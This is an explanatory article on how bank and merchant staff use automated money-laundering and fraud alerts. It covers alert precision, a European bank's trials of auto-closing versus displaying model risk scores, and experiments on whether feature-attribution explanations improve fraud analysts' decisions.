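# Why compliance staff rely on automated alerts, or do not

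## How automated compliance alerts work and what relying on them means

Banks must monitor their customers' payments for signs of crime and report their suspicions to the authorities. At larger banks, software does the initial screening for money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as lawful income) and other offences, in a process called transaction monitoring. When a payment or series of payments meets some condition, the software raises an alert. An investigator (called an analyst at some firms) then reviews the alert and decides whether it needs further action. Securities firms monitor trading in much the same way, and banks also screen customers and transfers against sanctions lists.

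American financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to the trade magazine ABA Banking Journal. A firm must send one to the authorities when it suspects crime. Investigators reviewed and closed many more alerts than that. Wrongly closing an alert lets a launderer carry on, while wrongly upholding one may put an innocent customer's name into a database that law enforcement agencies search. It therefore matters how investigators treat alerts and whether they have good reasons for doing so.

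### From a payment to a report

Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash at an American bank for the third time in two weeks. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay under that threshold, known as structuring, is a crime. Whether the bank's software flags the third deposit depends on a rule that someone at the bank chose long before.

The simplest rules are if-then statements that raise an alert when an amount or score exceeds a threshold. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, gives the example of a bank whose structuring filter reacts only when cash exceeds $10,000 in a day. (FFIEC is a council of federal bank regulators, and BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law.) That filter misses customers who keep their daily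 cash slightly below $10,000, as people who structure often do. A rule that adds up deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 over two weeks would work better. Management chooses the thresholds and, according to the manual, should document and explain them, test them periodically, and have someone independent check that the system detects what it should.

A big bank has many such rules. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank for two years. Its system checked each transaction against 70 to 100 rules and created an alert only when a transaction matched one. Other software compares a customer's activity with the customer's own past or with a group of similar customers, so a $9,500 transaction might be normal for a restaurant but trigger an alert for a student. FFIEC calls these systems "intelligent" but warns that a customer's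 history can mislead. If a check-cashing shop has always deposited large amounts of cash, another large deposit fits its history but is still suspicious, because such a shop ought to be withdrawing cash to pay its customers.

A bank can also use a model to score the alerts its rules generate. The European bank used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to give selected alerts a risk score from 1 to 100 for how unusual they looked. A bank can use these scores to put the highest-scoring alerts first in the queue, or to shorten the queue through automatic closure, in which software closes the lowest-scoring alerts before they reach an investigator. The European bank tried automatic closure in one of its trials.

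If the alert on the $9,500 is still open after all this, a coordinator puts it on an investigator's list with a deadline. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which proposes a software assistant for this work, lists the information a reviewer uses (AML is anti-money laundering). It includes the rule or score that triggered the alert, the transactions with their amounts, times and counterparties, and the customer's profile, such as line of business, ownership and earlier alerts. The reviewer also uses the bank's own policies and any notes on similar past cases. The investigator then closes the alert as innocent, keeps watching the account, or escalates the alert for deeper investigation. The investigator will probably close the alert if the profile describes a busy restaurant that has banked similar takings for years, but probably not if it describes a salaried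 nurse.

Escalated alerts go to case investigation. At the European bank, more advanced teams handle this step and can merge several alerts into one case. Large American banks may devote a department to each step, according to the FFIEC, while at a small bank the same employee might read the alert, research the customer and write the report. Someone then decides whether the facts justify a suspicious activity report. In the United States, the bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, normally within 30 days of first detecting the suspicious activity.

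The finished report is often short. In about 44% of the reports that firms filed in 2019, the narrative ran to half a page or less, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2020). The work behind each report varies widely. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, studied the costs of 11 banks for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). One community bank in the study mostly reported structuring, and spent under two hours investigating and writing up each incident. Another filed two reports all year, both on possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

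A bank that has submitted a report typically "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association (ABA). The ABA lobbies for banks and has a stake in the complaint, but the government's own auditors describe the same gap. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) traced it to law enforcement agencies, which mostly keep no data on how they used a report or what came of the case, so FinCEN has little to pass on. Congress had told the Department of Justice to compile such statistics every year, but none of the agencies that the department contacted supplied them.

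More than 72% of the staff GAO surveyed at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include suspicious activity reports, in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Many agencies search FinCEN's database directly, so a report can help convict someone without the bank that wrote it finding out.

Investigators seldom find out when they have closed an alert on a launderer or escalated one on an innocent customer. Their feedback is the opinion of colleagues, such as a coordinator, a case team or perhaps an auditor. Staff can therefore form a firm view of how good the alerts are from their own and their colleagues' judgments, without knowing whether those judgments were correct.

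### Why most alerts are false

Suspicious payments are rare, and rarity does surprising damage to the quality of alerts. The arithmetic is easiest to see with made-up figures.

A bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are suspicious. Its system catches 80% of the suspicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 800 alerts on suspicious transactions and 9,990 on innocent ones (1% of 999,000), or 10,790 in all. Its precision, the share of alerts that are justified, is 800 divided by 10,790, or about 7%. The other 93% are false positives, alerts on activity that review finds to be innocent. The remaining 200 suspicious transactions raise no alert, so investigators working through the alert queue will not see them.

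In general, let p be the share of transactions that are suspicious, c the share of these that the system catches, and f the share of innocent transactions that it wrongly flags. Then:

precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the false alerts, which are the second term of the denominator, far outnumber the true ones. For half of its alerts to be right, the made-up bank would need a system that flags only about one in 1,250 innocent transactions while still catching 80% of the suspicious ones.

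The bank could instead raise its threshold. Suppose the system then catches 60% of suspicious transactions and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. It raises 600 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so precision rises to 23% and the queue shrinks by three quarters, but missed cases double from 200 to 400. Investigators would notice the better alerts within a week, but it is much less clear who would notice the extra missed cases, because banks learn little about outcomes.

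The phrase "false-positive rate" causes confusion because people use it for two different numbers. Statisticians mean the share of innocent transactions that the system flags, while compliance departments usually mean the share of alerts that are false. In the first version of the example, the same system had a rate of 1% by the first definition and 93% by the second.

*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model that flagged 15% of innocent accounts and 60% of suspicious ones in a test on synthetic data. Half of its alerts were correct, but a fifth of the test accounts were suspicious, and according to the paper the share in real data is far lower. If one account in 1,000 were suspicious and the model flagged the same percentage of each group, about 0.4% of its alerts would be correct, or one in 250.

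### How many real alerts are false

The commonly cited claim that 90 to 98% of transaction monitoring alerts are false positives has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Gerlings and Constantiou give 95 to 98% in one place and over 90% in another, and credit both to a single 2020 paper by Han and colleagues. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, published in October 2026, still gives "above 95%" as an industry estimate.

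Counts from banks are better evidence, though they are few and not recent. One of the community banks in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation and nine to a report, or about 0.1% of the alerts. GAO says its 11 banks do not represent the industry. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, published by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby, 19 large US banks reported that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports per 100 alerts.

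That ratio only approximates precision. Some reports begin with a subpoena or an employee's tip rather than an alert, which raises the ratio. One report can also cover several alerts, which lowers it. With a ratio of 4 in 100, the second effect would have to far outweigh the first for most alerts to be good.

Official statistics are not much help on this point. FinCEN divides the work into six stages: maintaining the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning alerts into cases, evaluating the cases, keeping records of those that lead to no report, and filing. *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), by the law firm Sidley, points out that FinCEN's estimate of the burden on firms covered only the last three. Most alerts end in the stages it left out. FinCEN said it lacked the detailed data to estimate the cost of the whole process.

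Two recent sources report more favorable figures. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that 61% of the live alerts from a rule-based system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, were justified. *The State of AML Compliance in 2026*, by the market-research firm Liminal, reports that only 53% of banks have false-positive rates above 20%, and only 26% have rates above 40%. It is hard to see how Liminal's figures and the 2017 count could describe the same activity. Perhaps some banks reported the statisticians' false-positive rate. The money-mule figure deserves more weight because it comes from alerts in production, and it suggests that a system with a narrow target can avoid low precision.

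All of these numbers depend on investigators' decisions as well as the software's accuracy. In practice, a "false" alert is one that an investigator closed, because banks rarely learn the truth about a customer. If investigators dismiss good alerts, the measured false-positive rate rises and the system looks worse than it is. The system looks better than it is if they file reports to avoid blame, however weak the suspicion, which is known as defensive reporting.

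### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, so measuring it means looking at their decisions. A person can have one without the other. An investigator may think the alerts are worthless but escalate them anyway, because a manager will ask about the ones that were closed. Another may think highly of the software but close nine alerts in ten.

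At the European bank, Gerlings and Constantiou found no lack of trust in the model among investigators or the coordinators who plan their work. Yet one investigator told them that seeing an alert's priority label "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". The remark is about reliance, and a questionnaire about trust might well have missed it. It is one person's account in an interview, and nobody checked it against the alerts that the person closed.

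Whether reliance is a good thing depends on whether the system happened to be right. That gives four outcomes:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator follows it | Correct reliance | Overreliance |
| The investigator rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Staff follow an alert by escalating it, and they follow a low score or the absence of an alert by leaving the payment alone. Overreliance therefore includes both upholding a false alert and accepting a payment that should have raised concern because the software didn't flag it. For example, a bank teller overrelies on the system if they notice something odd at the counter but say nothing because they assume the system would have flagged it. In its manual, the FFIEC tells banks to train staff to refer such things themselves.

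When precision is low, a good investigator dismisses most alerts, so a high dismissal rate does not show underreliance. Of the made-up bank's 10,790 alerts at its first threshold, a perfect investigator would dismiss 9,990, or 93%.

But a 93% dismissal rate doesn't prove competence either. An investigator who escalated 800 alerts at random would also dismiss 93%, and would miss about 741 of the 800 suspicious payments. One who dismissed every alert would be right 93% of the time and catch no suspicious payments. We can tell almost nothing about whether reliance is well placed from the dismissal rate alone, without knowing which alerts the investigator dismissed and whether those alerts were correct. Experimenters can know this because they can choose cases whose answers they already know. Banks mostly can't, which is largely why so much of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments,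 and often from other professions.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, leads to overreliance. For example, an investigator sees a low score and then finds innocent explanations for strange counterparties. Alert fatigue, a declining response to alerts among people who receive many of them, leads to underreliance. This is a well-known problem with drug alerts in hospitals. The same person can suffer from both, skimming the alerts and trusting the scores. Reduced effort is not always a failure, however. Someone whose alerts are right 7% of the time has a decent reason to put less effort into each one than someone whose alerts are right 61% of the time.

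### What might move an investigator

One of four frequently proposed reasons why staff do or don't rely on alerts is explanation, meaning whether the alert comes with reasons the investigator can check. When a rule flags three cash deposits just under $10,000, the reason is more or less clear from the deposits themselves, but a risk score of 83 means little without an explanation of what went into it.

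Another factor is the alerts' track record, or how often they have been right before. At a precision of 7%, an investigator sees about 13 false alerts for every true one, which is bound to affect how they read the next. This track record is unusual, though, because the staff themselves judged whether most of the alerts were right.

Accountability concerns who answers for a mistake. US law protects banks and their employees from civil liability for the suspicious activity reports they file. That protection does not help an employee who closed an alert that should have become a report, so escalating may be safer for the individual. *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting*, by the accountancy firm KPMG, summarises October 2025 guidance confirming that the law does not oblige a firm to document a decision not to report. Many firms may still want a record. At the European bank, investigators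 write a comment on every alert they close.

The last cause is workload, which covers both the number of alerts and the time available for each. In GAO's sample, banks spent about 83% of their suspicious activity reporting costs on monitoring for suspicious activity and investigating alerts, and about 7% on completing and filing the reports. A bank that wants to save money will look first at the time its investigators spend on each alert. The four causes are hard to separate in practice, because a manager who raises a threshold improves the alerts' track record and reduces the workload at the same time.

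## A European bank that tried hiding and showing its model's risk score

The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied tried its risk-scoring model in two ways. First, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts by itself, and investigators never saw them. Then the bank showed its staff the scores and let them make every decision. The study's participants handle money-laundering alerts for a living, which is unusual in research on how staff work with a model.

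The unnamed bank began the project in 2018 because its false positives were increasing. The study was action research, in which researchers work with an organisation on a problem while they study it. Between August 2020 and August 2021, Gerlings carried out 23 interviews with developers, the team that validates the bank's models, transaction monitoring staff and people in risk and management. She also gathered material from meetings, emails and chat messages. Constantiou read the material afterwards as an outsider.

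The bank kept using its existing rules to raise alerts, and the model, a random forest, scored only the alerts from certain simpler rules. A model used this way can remove or reorder alerts but can't raise new ones, so it can't catch suspicious payments that the rules missed.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) proposes the same arrangement, with the same choice between suppressing false positives and putting true ones first. According to the paper, this doesn't reduce explainability, because every alert still comes from a rule. But the rule explains only why an alert appeared, and the awkward question at the European bank was why the model had closed one.

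### Closing alerts without an investigator

In the first design, which Gerlings and Constantiou call automation, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts if they fell within the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk that management had agreed to accept. This cut investigators' workload by about 20%. One investigator said it also helped the bank avoid having too many people at the start of the month who would then sit idle for the rest of it.

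The 20% saving is for investigators. The bank as a whole probably saved less, because a dedicated team checked the alerts the model had closed, at least while the bank was testing the design. The model had also removed some of the simple alerts, so the remaining ones were harder on average.

The saving probably did little to improve the alerts' track record either. At the made-up bank from earlier, 800 of the 10,790 alerts are justified. If a model closed a fifth of the alerts, all of them false, precision would rise from 7.4% to 9.3%. Investigators would have a noticeably shorter queue, but they would still see about ten false alerts for every true one, compared with twelve or thirteen before. If automatic closure changed how staff at the real bank treated the remaining alerts, the lighter workload is a more likely reason than the alerts' quality.

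The study does not report how often the checking team disagreed with the model. That rate would have been the best available evidence of how many suspicious alerts the model was closing, although a reliable estimate requires checking many alerts. If one in 200 closed alerts were suspicious, someone who reviewed 100 of them without error would still have about a 61% chance of finding none. The checkers also knew that the model had classified these alerts as innocent, which might have made them more likely to agree.

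Investigators had no part in this. A data scientist said the developers meant the model to be "completely invisible to investigators", and that it "doesn't really matter whether investigators understand it or not". The data scientist also said that investigators had told the developers in many conversations that they would like to understand it better.

Investigators were not responsible for alerts that the model closed. Gerlings and Constantiou place liability for those alerts with the developers and data scientists. They seem to mean responsibility within the bank, since a regulator would hold the bank responsible whether a person or a model had closed the alert.

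The industry's usual assurance about human control does not quite cover this design. NVB's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a 2026 white paper from the Dutch banks' association, stresses that analysts, and not automated systems, currently decide whether to file a report. But when a model closes an alert, it has in effect decided not to file one. (European and American law on human review is a separate matter.)

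### What an auditor would find

Suppose an auditor finds an alert in a customer's records that someone closed in March. If an investigator closed it, there is a written comment, which might say that the customer runs a restaurant and that the deposits match three years of takings. The auditor can check this and may find, for instance, that the restaurant shut in January, so the investigator's mistake is clear.

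If the model closed the alert, the auditor finds a score, say 4 out of 100. The score shows that the model rated the alert low risk, but not which facts led to that rating, whether the model had any information about the restaurant, or why it closed this alert and left a similar one open. A data scientist at the bank admitted that this was a risk, because nobody could "really say OK it closed because of this and that".

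The structure of a random forest makes this difficult. A single decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a person can follow it from top to bottom to see which answers led to the result. A random forest combines many trees with different questions, so there is no single path to follow.

Coordinators, who are each responsible for all the alert work for a particular country, were poorly equipped to answer such questions. One said that auditors might ask for the reasoning behind any action on an alert, as well as statistics such as the share of alerts that the model closed under each rule. The bank gave coordinators counts of closed alerts for each batch but no information on the model's accuracy. The developers had a monitoring system that showed error rates and data checks, but these would have meant little to a coordinator.

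Case investigators had a similar problem. When they combined several alerts into one case, the model might have closed some of them without recording a reason, and someone had to investigate those again. One investigator called this the main risk of the design. The extra work for the more advanced teams could offset part of the 20% saving, though the study doesn't measure how much.

A data scientist also told Gerlings that the team had an explanation that would help auditors but not investigators. This seems to conflict with the admission that nobody could fully explain the closures. Perhaps the team could describe how the model worked in general but could not account for individual alerts. A general description would help auditors check whether the model was working as the bank had approved, but auditors at this bank also ask about individual alerts.

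### Showing staff the score

The bank tried a second design, which the study calls augmentation, partly because of these difficulties. The model gave each alert a score and a low, medium or high risk level, which both coordinators and investigators could see, but it closed no alerts. Coordinators handed out the riskiest alerts first so that the bank would file suspicious activity reports sooner. Investigators decided what to do with every alert, so they were again responsible for every alert they closed.

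| | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Closes the lowest-scoring alerts | Gives alerts a score and a risk level |
| What investigators see | Only the alerts left open | Every alert, with its risk level |
| Who answers for a closed alert | Developers and data scientists | The investigator who closed it |
| Who needs an explanation | Auditors, case investigators and coordinators | The same people, and now investigators too |

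The last two rows are the study's main contribution. Investigators who never see a score or answer for it can do their job without knowing how the model works, but those who see the score and make the decision themselves need to know how reliable it is. *Perspectives on explainable AI in the financial sector*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), similarly finds that the relevant aspects of explainability depend on how the system is used.

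The bank did not explain the scores to its staff. "So, the low score. What does it mean?" one coordinator asked, and could not recall any document that explained it. Another worried that investigators would waste time "scratching their heads" over why an alert had scored high, which would delay reports when the aim was to speed them up.

Yet coordinators wanted to keep the score. When one of them heard that an update might remove it from the screen, they replied, "Don't take it away." Even an unexplained score is useful for putting alerts in order, as long as alerts with higher scores lead to reports more often. But an investigator has to decide about one particular customer, so it matters a great deal whether the score reflects the customer's strange counterparties or just an unusually large payment.

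Investigators paid attention to the risk level. One said that it "absolutely influences" how they treat an alert, though they had only looked at whether the priority was low, medium or high, never closely at the numbers. Another thought a hint that an alert would probably be closed could be useful, but feared that it might create "a mental bias". Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that investigators put less effort into alerts with low scores and more into those with high scores. This is a reasonable guess from what staff told them, but nobody timed the investigators or compared their decisions with and without the score.

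Staff can reasonably spend less effort on low-scoring alerts if those alerts are right less often. The label does harm when it changes how someone reads the evidence, so that the same odd payment looks more suspicious under one label than another.

This kind of harm would be hard for a bank to spot, and it could even make the model look good. For example, a bank might label 200 alerts by coin toss, 100 "high" and 100 "low", with seven suspicious alerts in each group. Without seeing the labels, investigators would escalate ten alerts from each group. When they see the labels, they escalate 15 "high" alerts and five "low" ones. If the bank has no other evidence and counts every escalated alert as justified, its records will show "high" alerts to be three times as reliable as "low" ones, although the labels contain no information. The real model's scores were presumably much better than a coin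 toss, but the bank could not tell how much better from decisions that the scores had influenced. To find out, it would need to hide the label on a random sample of alerts and compare the results.

### Whether staff trusted the model

Gerlings and Constantiou found no lack of trust in the model among staff under either design, and no algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to use an algorithm's judgment even when it is better than a person's. They point out that this goes against the common argument that a model needs explanations because staff will not accept it without them.

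This finding carries little weight for the first design, because the investigators never saw the model or the alerts it closed. They saw only a shorter queue, and it would have been hard for them to distrust a model they never dealt with that saved them a fifth of their work. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest a similar reason. If people become averse to algorithms by watching them make mistakes, these investigators had almost no chance to become averse, because the model's mistakes were among the alerts they didn't see.

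The second design is a fairer test because investigators saw the model's output. However, they could ignore the label, and the model never overruled them. Someone might be comfortable with such a label but much less comfortable with a system that closed an alert they thought was suspicious.

The interviews also can't show whether the scores led to more errors or fewer, because an investigator who wrongly closes an alert because it was labelled "low" doesn't usually find out. The study's finding of trust is compatible with either. The staff may also have been more polite than usual, since the interviewer took part in the project's daily meetings and their employer was keen to use the software.

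The interviews are better evidence of what staff wanted to know. People in several jobs asked for more information about the scores. At least one investigator said that a person looks at where the customer lives and which shops they use, while the model was probably looking only at transactions. That is a sensible doubt about what the model could take into account, and someone could have it and still think well of the model overall.

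### Hiding the score or explaining it

Gerlings and Constantiou weigh two remedies for the second design. The bank could remove the score from investigators' screens, or it could add an explanation in terms investigators use in their work. They tested neither remedy.

Removing the score is easy, and it lets investigators form their own view of each alert without puzzling over what the number means. But staff believed that a better-explained score could help investigators find what was wrong with an alert, and the bank would lose that benefit. Hiding the score may not fully work. If coordinators still use it to hand out the riskiest alerts first, investigators will soon realise that the first alerts they receive are supposed to be serious. Auditors would also still want to know how the model had ranked the alerts.

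Investigators would need an explanation they could use, and the tools that data scientists try first may not produce one. The study mentions LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simpler model. LIME produces a feature attribution, which is a weighted list of the inputs that pushed the score up or down. One of the bank's developers doubted that investigators would learn much from accuracy scores or explanations of single cases, but thought the team could build something understandable.

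*Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the 2026 paper on finding money mules, describes a team that tried both kinds of explanation with analysts in production. The first versions of the team's system showed a probability with a chart from SHAP, another feature-attribution method, which divides a model's score among its inputs. The analysts found the charts slow to read, and they had to know how the model defined each input, such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", which had a weight of +0.34. The team then had a large language model turn the attributions into short narratives, which described this example as a sudden rise in money coming in compared with the account's longer-term level.

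Analysts said the narratives helped them decide more quickly whether an alert deserved a deeper look. This supports the view that explanations should use investigators' own terms, but the developers collected this feedback on their own product, and it concerns only speed. The paper also cites a study by Cedro and Martens in which over 90% of non-experts found narratives of this kind convincing. This should slightly worry a compliance department, because a narrative can be just as convincing when the score behind it is wrong. Only experiments that compare people's decisions with known answers can show whether explanations improve those decisions.

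Based on the bank's evidence, explaining the score seems the better choice, provided the explanation names facts an investigator can check. An investigator who reads "Cash deposits tripled in March" can look at the account and may find that the customer, a restaurant, opened a second branch. The explanation also shows investigators what the model left out. If they see only "high", they have nothing to check and can only accept the score or ignore it.

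### Other studies of anti-money-laundering staff

The money-mule deployment matches the European bank's experience on explanations, but less closely on acceptance. Its developers report that the model's accuracy was not enough to get analysts to adopt the system, whereas Gerlings and Constantiou met no resistance. These findings may not conflict, because the money-mule analysts had to use the model's output to investigate an account, while investigators at the European bank could do their job without it. People can think well of a system and still not use it if it takes too long to use.

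A larger study suggests that a bank's procedures matter more to its staff than anything about the software. For *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) used five one-question polls in LinkedIn groups to survey 1,497 people who assess money-laundering risk, then interviewed nine experienced specialists. In one poll, 54% of the 344 respondents chose organisational policy as the biggest influence on the quality of a risk assessment decision. The study concludes that experts often rely heavily on their organisation's framework, sometimes at the expense of their own judgment, and fear repercussions if they depart from it. Some interviewees flagged transactions as a precaution even when there was no clear sign of crime.

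These polls did not cover model scores, and they recorded what people believe influences decisions, which may differ from what does. The respondents also chose to take part, and some worked outside finance. Still, the results suggest another explanation for why the investigator was swayed by a high-priority label. The label came from the bank, and an employee who ignored it and turned out to be wrong would have had to justify that decision, whatever they thought of the model. If that explanation is right, some apparent reliance on the software is really obedience to the employer, and a better explanation of the score would do little to change it.

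Little other research helps decide between these readings. *Reorienting the lens* argues that researchers and policymakers often overlook the experience of compliance professionals. *Position Paper* (2026), written for a workshop on explainable AI, argues that explanations in financial-crime systems still do not meet their users' needs, but it offers an argument and a research agenda rather than a test. In *An Exploratory Study of Sociotechnical Issues for Anti-Money Laundering Workers*, Pyper and Wiese (2026) still describe research on these workers as exploratory, more than five years after Gerlings began her interviews.

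## Fraud analysts who decided with and without explanations

A fraud analyst at an online shop does a faster version of an investigator's job. A model scores each transaction for the risk that someone is paying with a stolen card, and the analyst decides whether to let the doubtful ones through. Researchers like to study these decisions because cardholders dispute charges they didn't make, which usually reveals which transactions were fraudulent.

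Two experiments tested the same three professional fraud analysts on past transactions from one unnamed merchant. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the model's score nor an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used a more realistic test and found that the score helped but explanations didn't. The analysts worked on card fraud rather than money laundering, but these experiments are some of the best evidence on whether explaining an alert improves people's decisions about it.

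The merchant's model is a random forest, like the European bank's, and scores transactions from 0 to 1,000. Software approves those below 500, about 82%, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the ones in between, plus some that other rules flag. So they mostly see cases that are hard for the model to classify, and the scores of these cases fall in too narrow a range to help them much.

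### What a feature attribution contains

Suppose a transaction scores 560 when the average is 300. A feature attribution divides the extra 260 points among the model's inputs. Say only two inputs matter, a new delivery address and four purchases on the card in an hour.

SHAP divides the points according to how much each input adds to the score. With only the address, the score would be 380, and with only the purchases it would be 350. The address adds 80 points if SHAP counts it first and 210 if SHAP counts it second, so it gets the average, 145. The purchases add 50 points if counted first and 180 if counted second, so they get 115, and the two figures add up to 260. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added, or uses a shortcut that gives the same kind of answer.

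LIME instead makes thousands of altered copies of the transaction, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Jesus and colleagues used 5,000 copies. They also tested TreeInterpreter, which follows the transaction down each tree in the forest and credits each change in the prediction to the input that caused it.

The analysts saw the six inputs with the largest weights, described in plain language. Red marked the inputs that pushed the score towards fraud, and green marked those that pushed it away from fraud.

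The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter had an average of 53% of their six inputs in common, while LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5%, or between one and two inputs. LIME was also repetitive. It used 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. An investigator who copies the top reason into a case file might have copied a different one if the bank had chosen another method.

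Even a perfect attribution would explain only the model's score. The analyst would still have to find out whether, for example, a new address belongs to a thief or to a relative of the customer.

Some banks already give investigators this kind of explanation. One bank in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) gave its money-laundering investigators the most important features behind each flag. Compliance departments therefore also have reason to care whether such lists improve decisions.

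### When half the transactions were fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues ran their experiment in three stages. The analysts first reviewed 200 transactions with only the underlying data, such as addresses, payment details and the customer's history. They then reviewed 200 with the model's score as well, and finally 300 with each type of explanation added to the score. The researchers selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

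With the data alone, analysts took an average of 59.5 seconds and got 62.0% of decisions right. With the score, they took 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51.0%. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the method, but this recovery was not statistically significant and could easily be chance. The fall from 62.0% to 51.0% was significant only by the experiment's lenient standard, which accepted a one-in-ten risk of a false result.

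When half the cases are fraudulent, 51% is about what tossing a coin would achieve. But the test put the analysts at a disadvantage, because only about 15% of the transactions they normally review are fraudulent. They have good reason to approve most transactions in their normal work, and they did so here too. Even with the data alone, they caught only 36% of the fraud.

The share of fraud in the sample also affects which condition looks best. Suppose analysts caught the same percentage of frauds and wrongly blocked the same percentage of legitimate sales, but only 15% of transactions were fraudulent. Their accuracy would be about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78 to 80% with explanations, so data alone would no longer give the highest accuracy. Analysts might behave differently if they saw fewer frauds, but a bank shouldn't conclude from this experiment that its staff would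 do best without a model.

### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same three analysts transactions they had not seen before, with 500 in each condition. This time 15% were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could also escalate a transaction to a senior colleague, whereas before they could only approve or decline it.

The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, to test whether any benefit came from an explanation's content or merely from having one on the screen. The first kind listed random inputs from the model. The second listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address.

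| What analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
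| Data, score and random inputs | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, and they escalated less than half as many transactions. They became more accurate by blocking fewer legitimate sales, 12% instead of 18.7%, while catching almost the same share of fraud as before.

Most of the time saved with the score came from escalating fewer transactions. The researchers added ten minutes for every escalated transaction to represent the senior colleague's work. This penalty accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds with the data alone, and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score. Without it, analysts took about 44 seconds with the data and 38 with the score, a difference of only about six seconds.

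SHAP explanations slowed analysts down by 16 seconds, and TreeInterpreter explanations by 14. LIME explanations added six seconds, but that difference could have been chance. None of the three methods significantly improved any measure of the analysts' decisions or significantly reduced how often analysts escalated.

When the researchers replaced the real explanations with fake ones made of random inputs, analysts' accuracy was 82.7%, slightly higher than with SHAP. It should have fallen if the content of the explanations had been helping. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was using the same signals as the analysts. An analyst who has already noticed the new address and the four purchases learns little from a list that repeats them.

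Explanations may still have made analysts worse at catching fraud. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38 to 41% when they also had a real explanation. This difference was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a true decline of that size.

### What each mistake costs

Because 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, approving every one would have been 85% accurate, which is more accurate than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the revenue the merchant lost to wrong decisions, using estimates based on sales data and conversations with the analysts.

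If an analyst blocks an honest sale of $100, there is a 50% chance that the customer gives up on the purchase, an expected loss of $50. There is also a 10% chance that the merchant loses the customer, whose future purchases are worth another $300 on average, which adds $30. Blocking the sale therefore costs the merchant $80 on average.

Letting through a fraud of $100 costs $300. The merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and it risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card processors. (The paper gives this weight as minus 3, but a missed fraud has to count as a loss, so the calculation needs plus 3.)

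The measure divides these losses by what the merchant would have earned from perfect decisions:

revenue lost = (0.8 × honest sales blocked + 3 × frauds let through) / (4 × all honest sales)

All quantities are in dollars. The 4 is there because each honest sale brings in its own value now and three times that later.

Suppose two analysts each review 100 transactions of $100, 15 of them fraudulent. Anna blocks 15 honest sales and misses 5 frauds, so she is right 80% of the time and costs the merchant $2,700. Ben blocks 5 honest sales and misses 10 frauds. He is right 85% of the time but costs $3,400. The merchant should prefer Anna, even though Ben makes fewer mistakes.

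Analysts had their highest accuracy with LIME explanations, 83.2%, but also lost the most revenue, 11.6%, because they approved more transactions and let through more fraud than they did with the score alone. The differences in revenue lost between conditions were not statistically significant, even when the researchers tried other estimates, including fraud weights from 1 to 6.

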